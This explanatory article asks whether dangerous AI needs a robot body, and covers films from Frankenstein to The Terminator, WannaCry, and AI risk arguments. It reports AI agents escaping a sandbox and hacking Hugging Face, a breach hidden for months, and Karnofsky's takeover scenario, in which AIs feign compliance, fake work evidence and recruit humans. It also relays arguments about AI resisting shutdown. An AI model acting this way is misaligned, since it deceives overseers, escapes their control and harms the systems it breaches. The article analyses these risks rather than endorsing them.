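# Films, news media and the belief that dangerous AI must be a robot

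## What is the claim that films taught people to fear only robots?

Researchers and critics often say that films about killer robots, along with news stories that carry pictures of robots, have taught people to look for danger from artificial intelligence (AI) in machines with bodies and to overlook software. AI is the branch of computing that builds machines able to perceive, decide and act in pursuit of an objective. Most of the AI that people meet is software, such as search engines, chatbots and translation tools. *The Terminator* (1984), by contrast, follows a humanoid killing machine that travels back in time to murder the mother of a future resistance leader.

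People still discuss these films. In September, as warnings of human extinction filled the headlines, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, revisited the long history of killer AI in cinema for the American broadcaster NPR.

### AI with and without a body

In BBC News' *Reith Lectures*, an interview from 2021, the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines AI as machines that perceive, act and hopefully choose actions that achieve their objectives. He puts a thermostat at the bottom of the scale because it follows one human-written rule, and a self-driving car near the top because it had to learn much of its decision-making. There is no sharp line between the two, and the definition does not require a machine to have arms or legs.

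A robot is a machine with a body that moves or handles things, and many robots contain very little AI. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025), a survey of risks and policy, contrasts an industrial robot arm, which has a body but lacks autonomy and reasoning, with a chatbot, which can reason to some extent but has no body. Embodied AI combines reasoning with a physical body of its own, through which it senses and acts, as a delivery robot or a self-driving car does. Bodiless AI runs on ordinary computers and acts through networks, text or other people.

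If an AI model controlling a factory arm makes a bad decision, the arm may crush a worker's hand, but the damage is roughly limited to what the arm can reach. A chatbot agent, a program that carries out a series of actions on its own, has no arm, but with internet access it can send messages, run code and place orders. It can affect any connected machine it manages to get into and any person who does what it asks. Perlo and colleagues accept that such systems can cause harm, "but not directly in the physical world". Much of the disagreement is about how far the lack of direct physical action limits that harm.

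Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users intended. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an obedient car told to reach the airport as fast as possible. You may arrive chased by helicopters and covered in vomit, because the car did exactly what you asked. A trading program has no body, but it would make the same mistake if its target were badly chosen. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, treats the loss of control over a powerful AI system as an important case of it.

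A robot can be dangerous without being misaligned. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding each attack, and it may be doing exactly what its owner wants. The Future of Life Institute therefore lists such weapons as a separate danger from systems that pursue a useful goal by destructive means.

### The myth in its critics' words

The best-known statement of the misconception comes from the same institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* begins its discussion of risk with the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" and the picture that typically goes with such stories, of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. The institute says that such stories describe the scenario AI researchers do not worry about,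 and that they combine three mistakes, about consciousness, evil and robots.

On consciousness, the institute says that a driverless car hurts you just as much whether or not it feels anything. On evil, it says the worry is that AI will competently pursue the wrong goal, just as people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam do not hate ants. On robots, it says that a misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders or develop weapons that people cannot understand. Even if nobody could build robots, it could pay people to do its physical work or trick them into doing it.

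A person can make any one of these mistakes without the others. For example, someone may expect a malicious chatbot or an indifferent android. The institute's phrase about the internet connection refers specifically to a superhuman intelligence, so it does not establish what a weaker system could do from a laptop.

The institute blames journalists who are fixated on robots with shiny red eyes. Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, a 2016 list of myths, also blames the cinema. It describes the belief that AI and robotics carry the same risks as a common mistake, "perpetuated by an uncritical media and Hollywood films like the Terminator movies". It argues that an AI bent on destroying humanity would find a plague far more efficient than androids with machine guns. Saying that films perpetuate the mistake is a weaker claim than saying they created it, and neither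 list cites any study of what readers or filmgoers believe. Both assume that everyone in the field has already met the misconception.

Writers on AI risk were still answering the same doubt in 2025. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a digital AI to a crime boss who runs an empire from prison. The AI could get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. The page adds that an AI could also take over robots, but might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

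### Complaints that pull in different directions

Almost everyone who writes about AI seems to have a grievance against the Terminator. The grievances differ, and some of them contradict each other.

People who work on AI risk, or explain it to the public, tend to say that *The Terminator* makes their subject look silly. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021 that people imagine robots with guns that hate humanity, find the idea ridiculous, and dismiss the real risk along with it. The pseudonymous writer skluug, who quotes Piper in order to disagree, also quotes Yudkowsky complaining in 2018 about journalists who put a Terminator picture on every article. Yudkowsky objected more to the implied motive than to the robot bodies, saying that nobody serious expects computers to spontaneously develop a wish to be nasty. Stuart Armstrong objected in *AI risk summary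 published in “The Conversation”* that the Terminator has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence, the one trait worth worrying about.

skluug can fairly reply that Skynet, the AI behind the film's killing machines, is a defence computer network that turns on people because it sees them as a threat. Matthew Yglesias, who hosted Piper on the podcast, also defends the comparison in *The case for Terminator analogies*, but grants that most viewers remember an android who gets into fights.

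Some AI scientists think the Terminator makes people afraid of something that will not happen. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply the goals. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain dominance, and dominance helped them reproduce, so people now assume that anything intelligent will want to rule. Because AI did not go through natural selection, it had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and Zador and LeCun see no reason why it should want to take over. They would rather people worried about weapons, lost jobs and failures in systems that lives depend on. Walid Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, calls talk of an existential threat bad science fiction. According to the summary line of Quanta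 Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), tales of AI acquiring a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models.

Zador and LeCun's argument, if correct, applies to software as well as robots. They describe the popular fear as one of "power-hungry robots", yet the two villains they name, Skynet and HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, are both computers. They disagree with safety researchers about goals. Peter McIntyre, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave Gizmodo the usual answer, which is that an AI with the goal of maximising one company's profits at any cost could work out that people would object. It would then have a reason to stop them from switching it off, because it cannot reach its goal while it is off. On this view, an AI could be dangerous without a survival instinct if it had a goal and enough intelligence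 to protect it.

A third group, mostly scholars and campaigners concerned with ethics and power, objects that robots and rogue machines distract from the harm AI is already doing and from the people responsible for it. APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, complains that images such as Skynet get in the way of asking who controls AI. The AI Myths project adds that pictures of shiny white humanoids misrepresent AI and reinforce stereotypes of race and gender. The essay *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* gives examples of neglected harms, such as systems that wrongly mark people as criminal suspects. It also includes police robots and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians, so it plainly does not object to worrying about machines with bodies.

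These critics would still object if the public feared an invisible superintelligence instead of an android. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) counts warnings about autonomous superintelligent entities among the "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, whom the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes with approval in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, want more weight given to urgent risks, including what governments and corporations may do with the systems they already have. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, objects to the robot image because it hides the danger of a runaway intelligence.

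### Five claims inside one charge

The claim that films taught people to fear only robots combines at least five claims, and each could be true even if the next is false.

1. Films and news reports mostly show dangerous AI with a body.
2. People picture robots when someone mentions AI.
3. People believe that AI cannot seriously harm anyone unless it has robot bodies.
4. Films and news reports cause those pictures and beliefs.
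5. The pictures and beliefs affect what governments, companies and researchers do about AI.

Counting robots in a sample of films or news photographs can test what the media show, but not what audiences conclude from it. To learn whether people think AI needs a robot body to be dangerous, researchers have to ask about software directly. Asking what comes to mind at the word "AI" is not enough. It is even harder to show that films caused the belief, because people who already fear robots may choose to watch films about them, and the fear is older than the Terminator. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who write about the safety of physical AI, point to the 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, a story about murderous robots. Modern films may repeat this old fear without having caused it. These images also don't necessarily determine policy, since a minister who pictures the Terminator when AI is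 mentioned may still sign a law that covers chatbots.

### Picturing robots and requiring them

Critics most often confuse the claim about what people picture with the claim about what they believe AI needs in order to do harm. The robot association is the habit of thinking of robots when AI comes up. A person can have this habit without holding the robot requirement, the belief that AI cannot seriously harm people unless it has robot bodies.

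Russell associates AI with robots but doesn't treat a robot body as necessary for AI to be dangerous. When the BBC asked in a 2021 interview where AI was heading, Russell described a town that needs a new school. Robots would arrive, including trucks and construction machines, and the school would be standing a week later. When the interviewer turned to danger, Russell's first reason for concern was software. Russell said that current algorithms fall far short of general human ability, but that billions of them running at once can still have a very big effect on the world. Russell was also worried about armed drones and gave a separate lecture on them.

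Many founding papers in safety research also use imaginary robots as examples, as Perlo and colleagues note, but nobody suspects their writers of thinking software is harmless. Illustrations are also a poor guide to what writers believe. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (2025) sets out to correct misconceptions, but carries a picture of robots working at laptops. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) discusses generative AI models and the people who might misuse them, beneath an image of a robot staring at knives.

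People can also believe that AI needs a robot body to be dangerous without associating AI with robots. According to the essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, newcomers to the subject often fixate on the idea that a computer cannot harm anyone because it has no limbs. They may be picturing a beige box on a desk, and they could reach this conclusion without having seen a film. If many people reason this way, replacing every robot photograph in the news with a picture of a server would not change their minds, and might even reassure them.

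The newsletter Understanding AI argues, more carefully, that intelligence alone does not give anyone control of the world. It says control also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. It recommends keeping people firmly in charge of the physical world by being cautious about humanoid robots and military drones and protecting power plants better against hacking. This view does not require a dangerous AI to be a robot, because the concern about hacking allows that software might do damage through machines people have already built.

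## Can an AI without a body do serious harm?

Software could harm people in at least four ways. It can break into computers that hospitals, banks and other services depend on. It can get people to act for it by persuading, paying or deceiving them. It can operate machines already connected to a network, and it can supply plans that others carry out. The software doesn't need a body for any of this, though it often relies on people or machines to act physically. The evidence for serious harm is much stronger for some of these ways than for others.

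### A cyberattack from start to finish

The best-documented example is WannaCry, a ransomware attack that people launched without using a robot. Ransomware is a program that locks computers and demands payment to unlock them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the official account by Britain's public spending watchdog, puts the number of affected computers at more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries. The attack hit the National Health Service (NHS) in England hard, although it did not specifically target the NHS.

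The hospitals had been warned repeatedly. In 2014 the government wrote to NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, about replacing outdated software such as Windows XP. In March and April 2017 NHS Digital, which looked after the health service's technology, sent critical alerts asking trusts to install a security update. It had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed. Every organisation that WannaCry infected had Windows machines that either lacked the update or were too old for Microsoft to support.

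The WannaCry attack began on the morning of Friday 12 May 2017, and by 4 pm NHS England had declared a major incident. Staff at 34 trusts could not get into their devices. These included medical equipment such as MRI scanners, according to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019). Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption. Some had switched off their email and other systems because central advice came too late, and their staff went back to pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts, in places from London to Cumbria, had to send emergency patients elsewhere. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch, and the program stopped locking devices.

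NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated the total at 19,494 by assuming the normal ratio of follow-up appointments to first appointments, and told the National Audit Office that it did not plan to establish the actual number. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, repeats the estimate as about 19,000. Nobody collected figures on cancelled appointments with family doctors or on ambulances diverted to other hospitals.

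Ghafur and colleagues later compared hospital records from infected and uninfected trusts. At the infected trusts, they found about 13,500 extra outpatient cancellations, 6% fewer admissions and £5.9 million of lost activity. Their count should be lower than the national estimate because it excludes hospitals that shut down their own systems as a precaution.

Researchers who studied the WannaCry attack found no increase in deaths in emergency departments. They call mortality a crude measure of harm, and point out that at least 139 patients with possible cancer had urgent appointments cancelled. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, which is mainly about how hospitals share data, did find that trusts affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. This is weak evidence that the attack killed anyone, because the disruption lasted about a week while the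 index covers the whole year, and a hospital that neglects its computers may have other problems too. An attack can also harm hospitals that the software never reached. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one healthcare provider to disruption at nearby emergency departments.

A program with no body and no understanding of what a hospital is disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts within a day. The disruption was still far from catastrophic. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 kept treating emergencies all weekend. Staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones, and by the following Tuesday only two hospitals were still turning emergency patients away. Luck also limited the damage, since the kill switch might have taken longer to find.

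### AI agents that break in

WannaCry's makers had to write their program and release it. In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems without anyone telling them to.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. This happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reports that a model got out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain a test), reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers.

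When Hugging Face tried to defend itself with AI, the guardrails on one lab's model got in the response team's way, and the team ended up using an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026). The incident is good evidence that an AI agent can get out of a test and into another company's computers. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can cause physical harm, because this one entered a repository of AI models, not a hospital or a power grid.

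In June an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". More worryingly, the government did not hear about the breach until September, about three months later. That delay casts doubt on the common claim that somebody would notice a misbehaving AI and switch it off.

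A controlled test gives a better idea of what such agents can do when they try. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) how OpenAI's two newest models fared against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute built the network with strong security controls and deliberately left no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

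The change came quickly. No model had completed the AI Security Institute's earlier test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, until April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote of the harder network that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reasons not to read the result as a forecast of what will happen to real companies. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A defended network might well have detected the intrusion. Breaking into a network also does not by itself hurt anyone. But WannaCry needed very little skill to cause its damage because so many hospitals had left their computers open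 to attack, so a capable intruder would not necessarily face strong defences.

### Getting people to act

An AI without a body can ask people to act for it, and there is now some evidence that they might do what it asks. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

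The donations matter because people gave money rather than just answering a questionnaire. But donating is legal and quick, and few people need to hide it from their families. Persuading a power-station engineer to sabotage a turbine would be much harder, and the engineer might report the attempt. Each additional person recruited would also make the plot more likely to be discovered.

An AI would not always need to persuade anyone of anything unusual, though. People often do small jobs for strangers, and they seldom ask what the whole project is for. A courier who delivers a parcel or a landlord who rents out a warehouse may be doing something ordinary. Renting computers is easier still, because the customer usually does not have to appear in person. This makes secrecy less of a problem, at least for tasks that can be split into innocent-looking pieces. It is uncertain how much an AI could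 do this way, and a study of donations does not measure it.

### Other people's machines, and plans for other people

The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* takes the first half of its title from a computer worm discovered in 2010. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site by changing the commands that controlled them. People made it, but it shows that software can break heavy machinery if it gains control of the equipment that runs it.

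More machines are now controlled over networks, and many of them can move. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, points out that millions of robots are already in use if you count drones, autonomous cars and household machines. It describes these robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be AI. An attacker who found a weakness common to many of them might cause collisions, block roads or fly drones into crowds. In the paper's worst cases, a hostile state or a misaligned AI directs thousands of machines at once.

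Nobody has carried out any of these scenarios on that scale. They also blur the line between AI with and without a body. A program on a distant server that takes over a delivery van has no body of its own, but it can use the van as one while it controls it. Somebody who worries only about robots might look for the danger in the wrong place. The van is what runs people over, but inspecting its software would not reveal an attacker that had yet to break in.

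An AI can also contribute to deaths without controlling any machine, by influencing what people do. Kellman and Bahr describe Lavender, Israeli software that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants and helps the armed forces draw up lists of potential targets. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine the targets independently, together with senior officers. Outsiders can't easily tell how many strikes would have gone differently without the ranking. A mistake in Lavender's scores could get someone killed even if the system is not misaligned.

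A frightening possibility is that an AI could give someone a plan for a biological or chemical weapon. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, and its research covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking. Somebody with a plan would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid getting caught, and an AI can help with these tasks more easily than it can do them. The danger therefore depends on how much of the difficulty of making a weapon comes from a lack of knowledge.

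### Why bodies still matter

There is still a strong case for worrying about robots. Autonomous weapons are the clearest example, because they can kill without hacking a system or persuading anyone. In 2016 Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, compared a possible autonomous weapon to a Terminator, with "no conscience to what happens on the battlefield".

Soldiers can refuse an order, desert or tell a journalist, so a tyrant who wants to attack a crowd has to find people willing to do it and keep them willing. Replacing soldiers with machines removes that check. An AI that depends on people to act in the physical world faces the same check, because each of them can refuse, but an AI with enough robots no longer needs their cooperation.

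Embodied machines also fail in ways that are immediately dangerous. A chatbot's user has some time to doubt a wrong answer, but a self-driving car that misreads the road may hit a pedestrian before they can react. Such a car is a sensible guess for the AI system most likely to kill somebody on your street this year.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Causing serious harm is very different from causing extinction, and some of the disagreement about robots comes from switching between the two. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test whether AI could cause extinction. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want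 to.

The team first considered nuclear war. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI somehow fired them all, the team thought the blasts, fallout and cold that followed would probably leave survivors, because people live in too many places. The team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But isolated communities would cut themselves off, so extinction would also require something to seek them out.

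Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to get factories to produce that much gas without international monitors stopping them.

Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need four things, and without any one of them the attempt would fail:

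1. It would have to acquire the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people to support it.

Only the last of these clearly calls for robots. An AI might gain control of a chemical plant through networks or through the people who work there. But after society had collapsed, someone or something would have to continue the killing, and few human helpers would be left by then.

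RAND's answer is a good corrective to the idea that a clever enough program could wipe out humanity in an afternoon, but it is less reassuring than it first sounds. A disease that killed about eight billion people and left 800,000 alive would not count as extinction. Existential risk also includes an AI taking control and keeping it, and conquerors have rarely needed to kill everyone in a country to rule it. The RAND team did not set out to measure how hard such a takeover would be.

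### Karnofsky's population of remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks an AI might not need to be especially brilliant or have a body to take control. He made this argument in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He starts with a great many copies of a bodiless AI that is about as capable as a person and can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

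The number of copies comes from a simple calculation. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes about 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations, and that running one copy takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. If the company used the same amount of computing to run the system, it would get

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work.

A year has about 30 million seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year each. The copies would equal around 6% of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. They could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

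The result depends on these assumed figures. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million, which would still be a large workforce of skilled workers who never sleep. Karnofsky took the figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing those that fit an early arrival of such AI, around 2036. The report's central estimates would give a higher number of copies, because they assume that training takes more computing too.

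Karnofsky then answers the objection that the AIs would have no bodies. They could recruit human allies, make money through research and trading, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. Karnofsky asks us to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

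Karnofsky expects the AIs to foresee that people could switch off the computers, and to behave themselves until they had somewhere safe to run. Human allies could rent buildings and servers for them, so that everything officially belonged to people. Or the AIs might stay on a company's machines and fake evidence that they were doing their assigned work.

The argument is persuasive about how much a large population of AIs could do without bodies, but weaker on how they would coordinate. Karnofsky supposes that the AIs are hostile and work together, and leaves the reasons for other essays. Different companies and governments would be running many of them, often for opposing purposes, and some would be looking for signs of such a plot. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power would not help if the AIs sided with each other against people. That is true, but it assumes they would take the same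 side, which is the hard part to explain. Any building the AIs rented would also be in some country, where the police could raid it or the electricity supplier could cut it off. Karnofsky admits that the details are speculative and asks readers not to count on any one way of stopping such a population.

In Karnofsky's scenario, once the AIs have a secure base, they buy property, build factories and make robots, drones and other military equipment. They might also get people to manufacture robots with hidden access that lets the AIs take them over later. The AIs can become dangerous without bodies, but they may have to acquire some machines before they can win.

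### Who would keep the power on?

An AI would probably still need people after it had done serious harm, because computers wear out and need electricity all the time. Someone has to mend the power lines, refuel or repair the generators, and replace chips that fail. New chips come from some of the most complicated factories in the world, which depend on other factories for their chemicals and machinery, and those depend on mines, ports and lorries. An AI that killed or incapacitated everyone while people still did this work would soon shut down.

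That gives an AI that wants to survive a good reason not to attack early. The argument about manpower and infrastructure in the newsletter Understanding AI is sound on this point. But the protection would last only as long as people remained hard to replace, and it wouldn't stop an AI that didn't care about surviving or one that could make people keep working.

How long people remain hard to replace depends partly on how fast the number of robots grows. Most of today's robots would be no help in a power station. A delivery drone, for example, cannot rewire a transformer. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues worry most about robots that move easily, handle objects skilfully and carry powerful computers. They quote a 2024 forecast that widespread use of humanoid robots within ten years "appears increasingly feasible". They warn that if advanced AI arrived as well, millions of robots might be "a software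 update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

If robots could help build more robots, their numbers would grow by doubling, and they could spread much faster than other machines. Going from a million capable robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if each takes a year and two and a half years if each takes three months. These times are only illustrations. The real pace would depend on whatever was slowest to expand, such as mining, motors, chips or electricity, and people would have to do much of the work at first. AI that is good at engineering might remove some of these bottlenecks, but some physical steps, such as letting concrete set, would still take time.

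An AI crisis can be serious before any robots are involved. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a cyberattack. In the second turn, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through the world's computer networks and undermining economies and armed forces. An exercise cannot show that this will happen, but when national security specialists wanted to imagine AI out of control, they chose a cyberattack, even though they named the exercise after robots.

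### Which harms need robots

An AI can steal data, commit fraud or shut down hospital computers without a robot, and people might die as a result. In 2017, WannaCry showed how much disruption ordinary software could cause, and the agents of 2026 can break into much better protected networks on their own. Large attacks on power or water would probably also work without robots, by misusing the system's own equipment, although nobody has tested an AI agent on that scale.

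An AI without a body would need human helpers for any plan that involves handling things no network controls. Someone might have to make a pathogen in a laboratory, collect a delivery or guard a building full of servers. The AI might pay, frighten or fool these people, or they might sincerely support it, and some might never learn who they were working for. An AI with access to enough robots could do without human helpers, which is one good reason to be careful about who can control the robots.

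An AI may need robots only if it gets rid of people altogether, since something would then have to run the power stations and chip factories. An AI that left people alive and kept them working, through pay or threats, might hold on to power with few robots or none. It would have to keep many people obedient for a long time, and none of the tests and incidents of 2026 comes close to showing whether an AI could do that.

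## Why do films give dangerous AI a body, and how often?

Storytellers gave artificial beings a body long before anyone built a computer. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an overview of about 3,000 years of such stories, begins with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus forges loyal golden women to help him move around his workshop. In another Greek legend, a bronze giant called Talos patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates. The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* calls Talos the first killer robot. Software did not exist, so Greek poets usually imagined an intelligent artefact as a moving statue.

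### From Frankenstein's creature to the Terminator

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) supplied the plot in which a creation turns on its maker. Victor Frankenstein assembles a creature from parts of dead bodies and then abandons it, and the creature takes revenge by killing people he loves. Although the creature contains no machinery, the novel became the model for stories about machines that turn on their makers. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov later called the fear of such revolts the "Frankenstein complex".

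Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) replaced the single creature with a workforce. A company manufactures artificial workers and sells them around the world, until they rebel and kill almost everybody. Čapek called them robots, from a Czech word for forced labour, and English took the word from the play. These robots are also made of artificial flesh, so actors could play them with little costume. The plot requires them to have bodies because the company sells them as factory workers, who need hands.

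Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927) made the robot metal. An inventor builds a metal woman and gives it the face of Maria, whom the city's poor workers trust, so that the double can lead them astray. When the workers burn it, the human face disappears and exposes the metal underneath. Lang's robot is mostly a tool that powerful people use to deceive others, which makes it closer to a faked video than to Čapek's rebels.

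*The Terminator* combined these elements. Its killer has a metal skeleton under living skin, like the false Maria, and belongs to an army of machines trying to wipe out humanity, like the robots of *R.U.R.* Its relentless pursuit also had a precedent in *Westworld* (1973), where a robot gunslinger hunts a guest in a theme park. James Cameron's film added the metal skull with glowing red eyes, an image people can understand without knowing the plot.

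In *Ex Machina* (2014), the robot's main weapon is conversation. Ava, who is locked in a remote research facility, persuades a young programmer to help her escape and then leaves him trapped there. In *Untold AI video*, part of a long study of AI on screen, Noessel connects the film with the AI box problem, the question of whether people could keep an AI confined if it could talk to its guards. A text window would be enough to pose that problem, but Ava's face and body make the programmer's infatuation easier to believe and give the audience someone to watch.

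### Why the machine looks like a person

The 2018 report came from a project that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Between May 2017 and May 2018 they held four workshops for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, historians, film scholars, journalists and politicians. The report gives three reasons why fictional AI so often looks human:

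1. People, at least in the West, regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in human form. They did the same with gods, angels and demons.
2. Intelligent machines in stories often do human jobs. Hephaestus's golden women replace servants, and C-3PO in *Star Wars* works as a translator and diplomat.
3. Film and television need bodies on the screen, and the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it.

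The first two reasons apply to novels as much as to films. The third, the need for actors, should matter mainly on screen. If it explains the bodies, novelists should write about bodiless AI more freely than filmmakers do. The Royal Society's examples of bodiless AI fit this, because they all come from books. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), for example, an AI runs on a mainframe computer and takes on several personalities, both male and female. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds run a whole society. The explanation is plausible, but a handful of examples cannot prove it.

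None of the three reasons explains why the machine is dangerous. Kanta Dihal, one of the project's researchers, explains it in the University of Cambridge's overview by pointing to the laws Asimov invented to stop robots from harming people: "if Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Once a writer has decided that something must go wrong, a robot is convenient because the hero can run away from it, fight it and crush it, whereas stopping a misbehaving program on a rented server would mostly involve typing.

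The workshops are a good guide to what specialists think, but nobody at them counted films. The report describes a "strong tendency" towards human form and states that it is not a systematic review. It covers only the English-speaking West and focuses on Britain. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction. Generations of Japanese children have grown up fond of Doraemon, so a body alone evidently does not make an AI frightening.

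The project's summary page, the Royal Society's *AI narratives*, describes the typical public idea of AI as "an embodied, super-human intelligence" and says that hundreds of years of stories shaped it. Four workshops of experts could not establish what the public typically thinks or where that idea came from.

### Dangerous AI without a body

Stories about intelligent machines that cannot walk or hit anyone are also old. In the Middle Ages, people told of a bronze head that could answer any question, and the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste were rumoured to have made one. The stories end badly, sometimes with a terrified layperson smashing the head. Since the head could not physically hurt anyone, people presumably feared its knowledge or the source of its makers' power.

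E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is the first great modern example. The Royal Society's report dates it to 1928, when Forster reprinted it in a collection. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide machine provides air, food and conversation, and they come to worship it. When the machine breaks down, people die because they no longer know how to live without it, not because it attacks them. The danger in the story is dependence, which English hospitals experienced on a much smaller scale when the WannaCry ransomware forced staff to go back to pen and paper.

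The most famous bodiless AI in film is probably HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL has a calm voice and a red camera lens. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) traces HAL's murder of crew members to two conflicting orders, to give the astronauts accurate information and to hide the real purpose of their mission from them. In an early screenplay, Mission Control blames a conflict between HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie". HAL starts to treat the crew as a threat to the mission, kills one astronaut outside the ship, causes the deaths of others in suspended animation, and refuses to let Dave Bowman back in. It does all this with equipment that people had installed for the crew's benefit, such as life support and doors.

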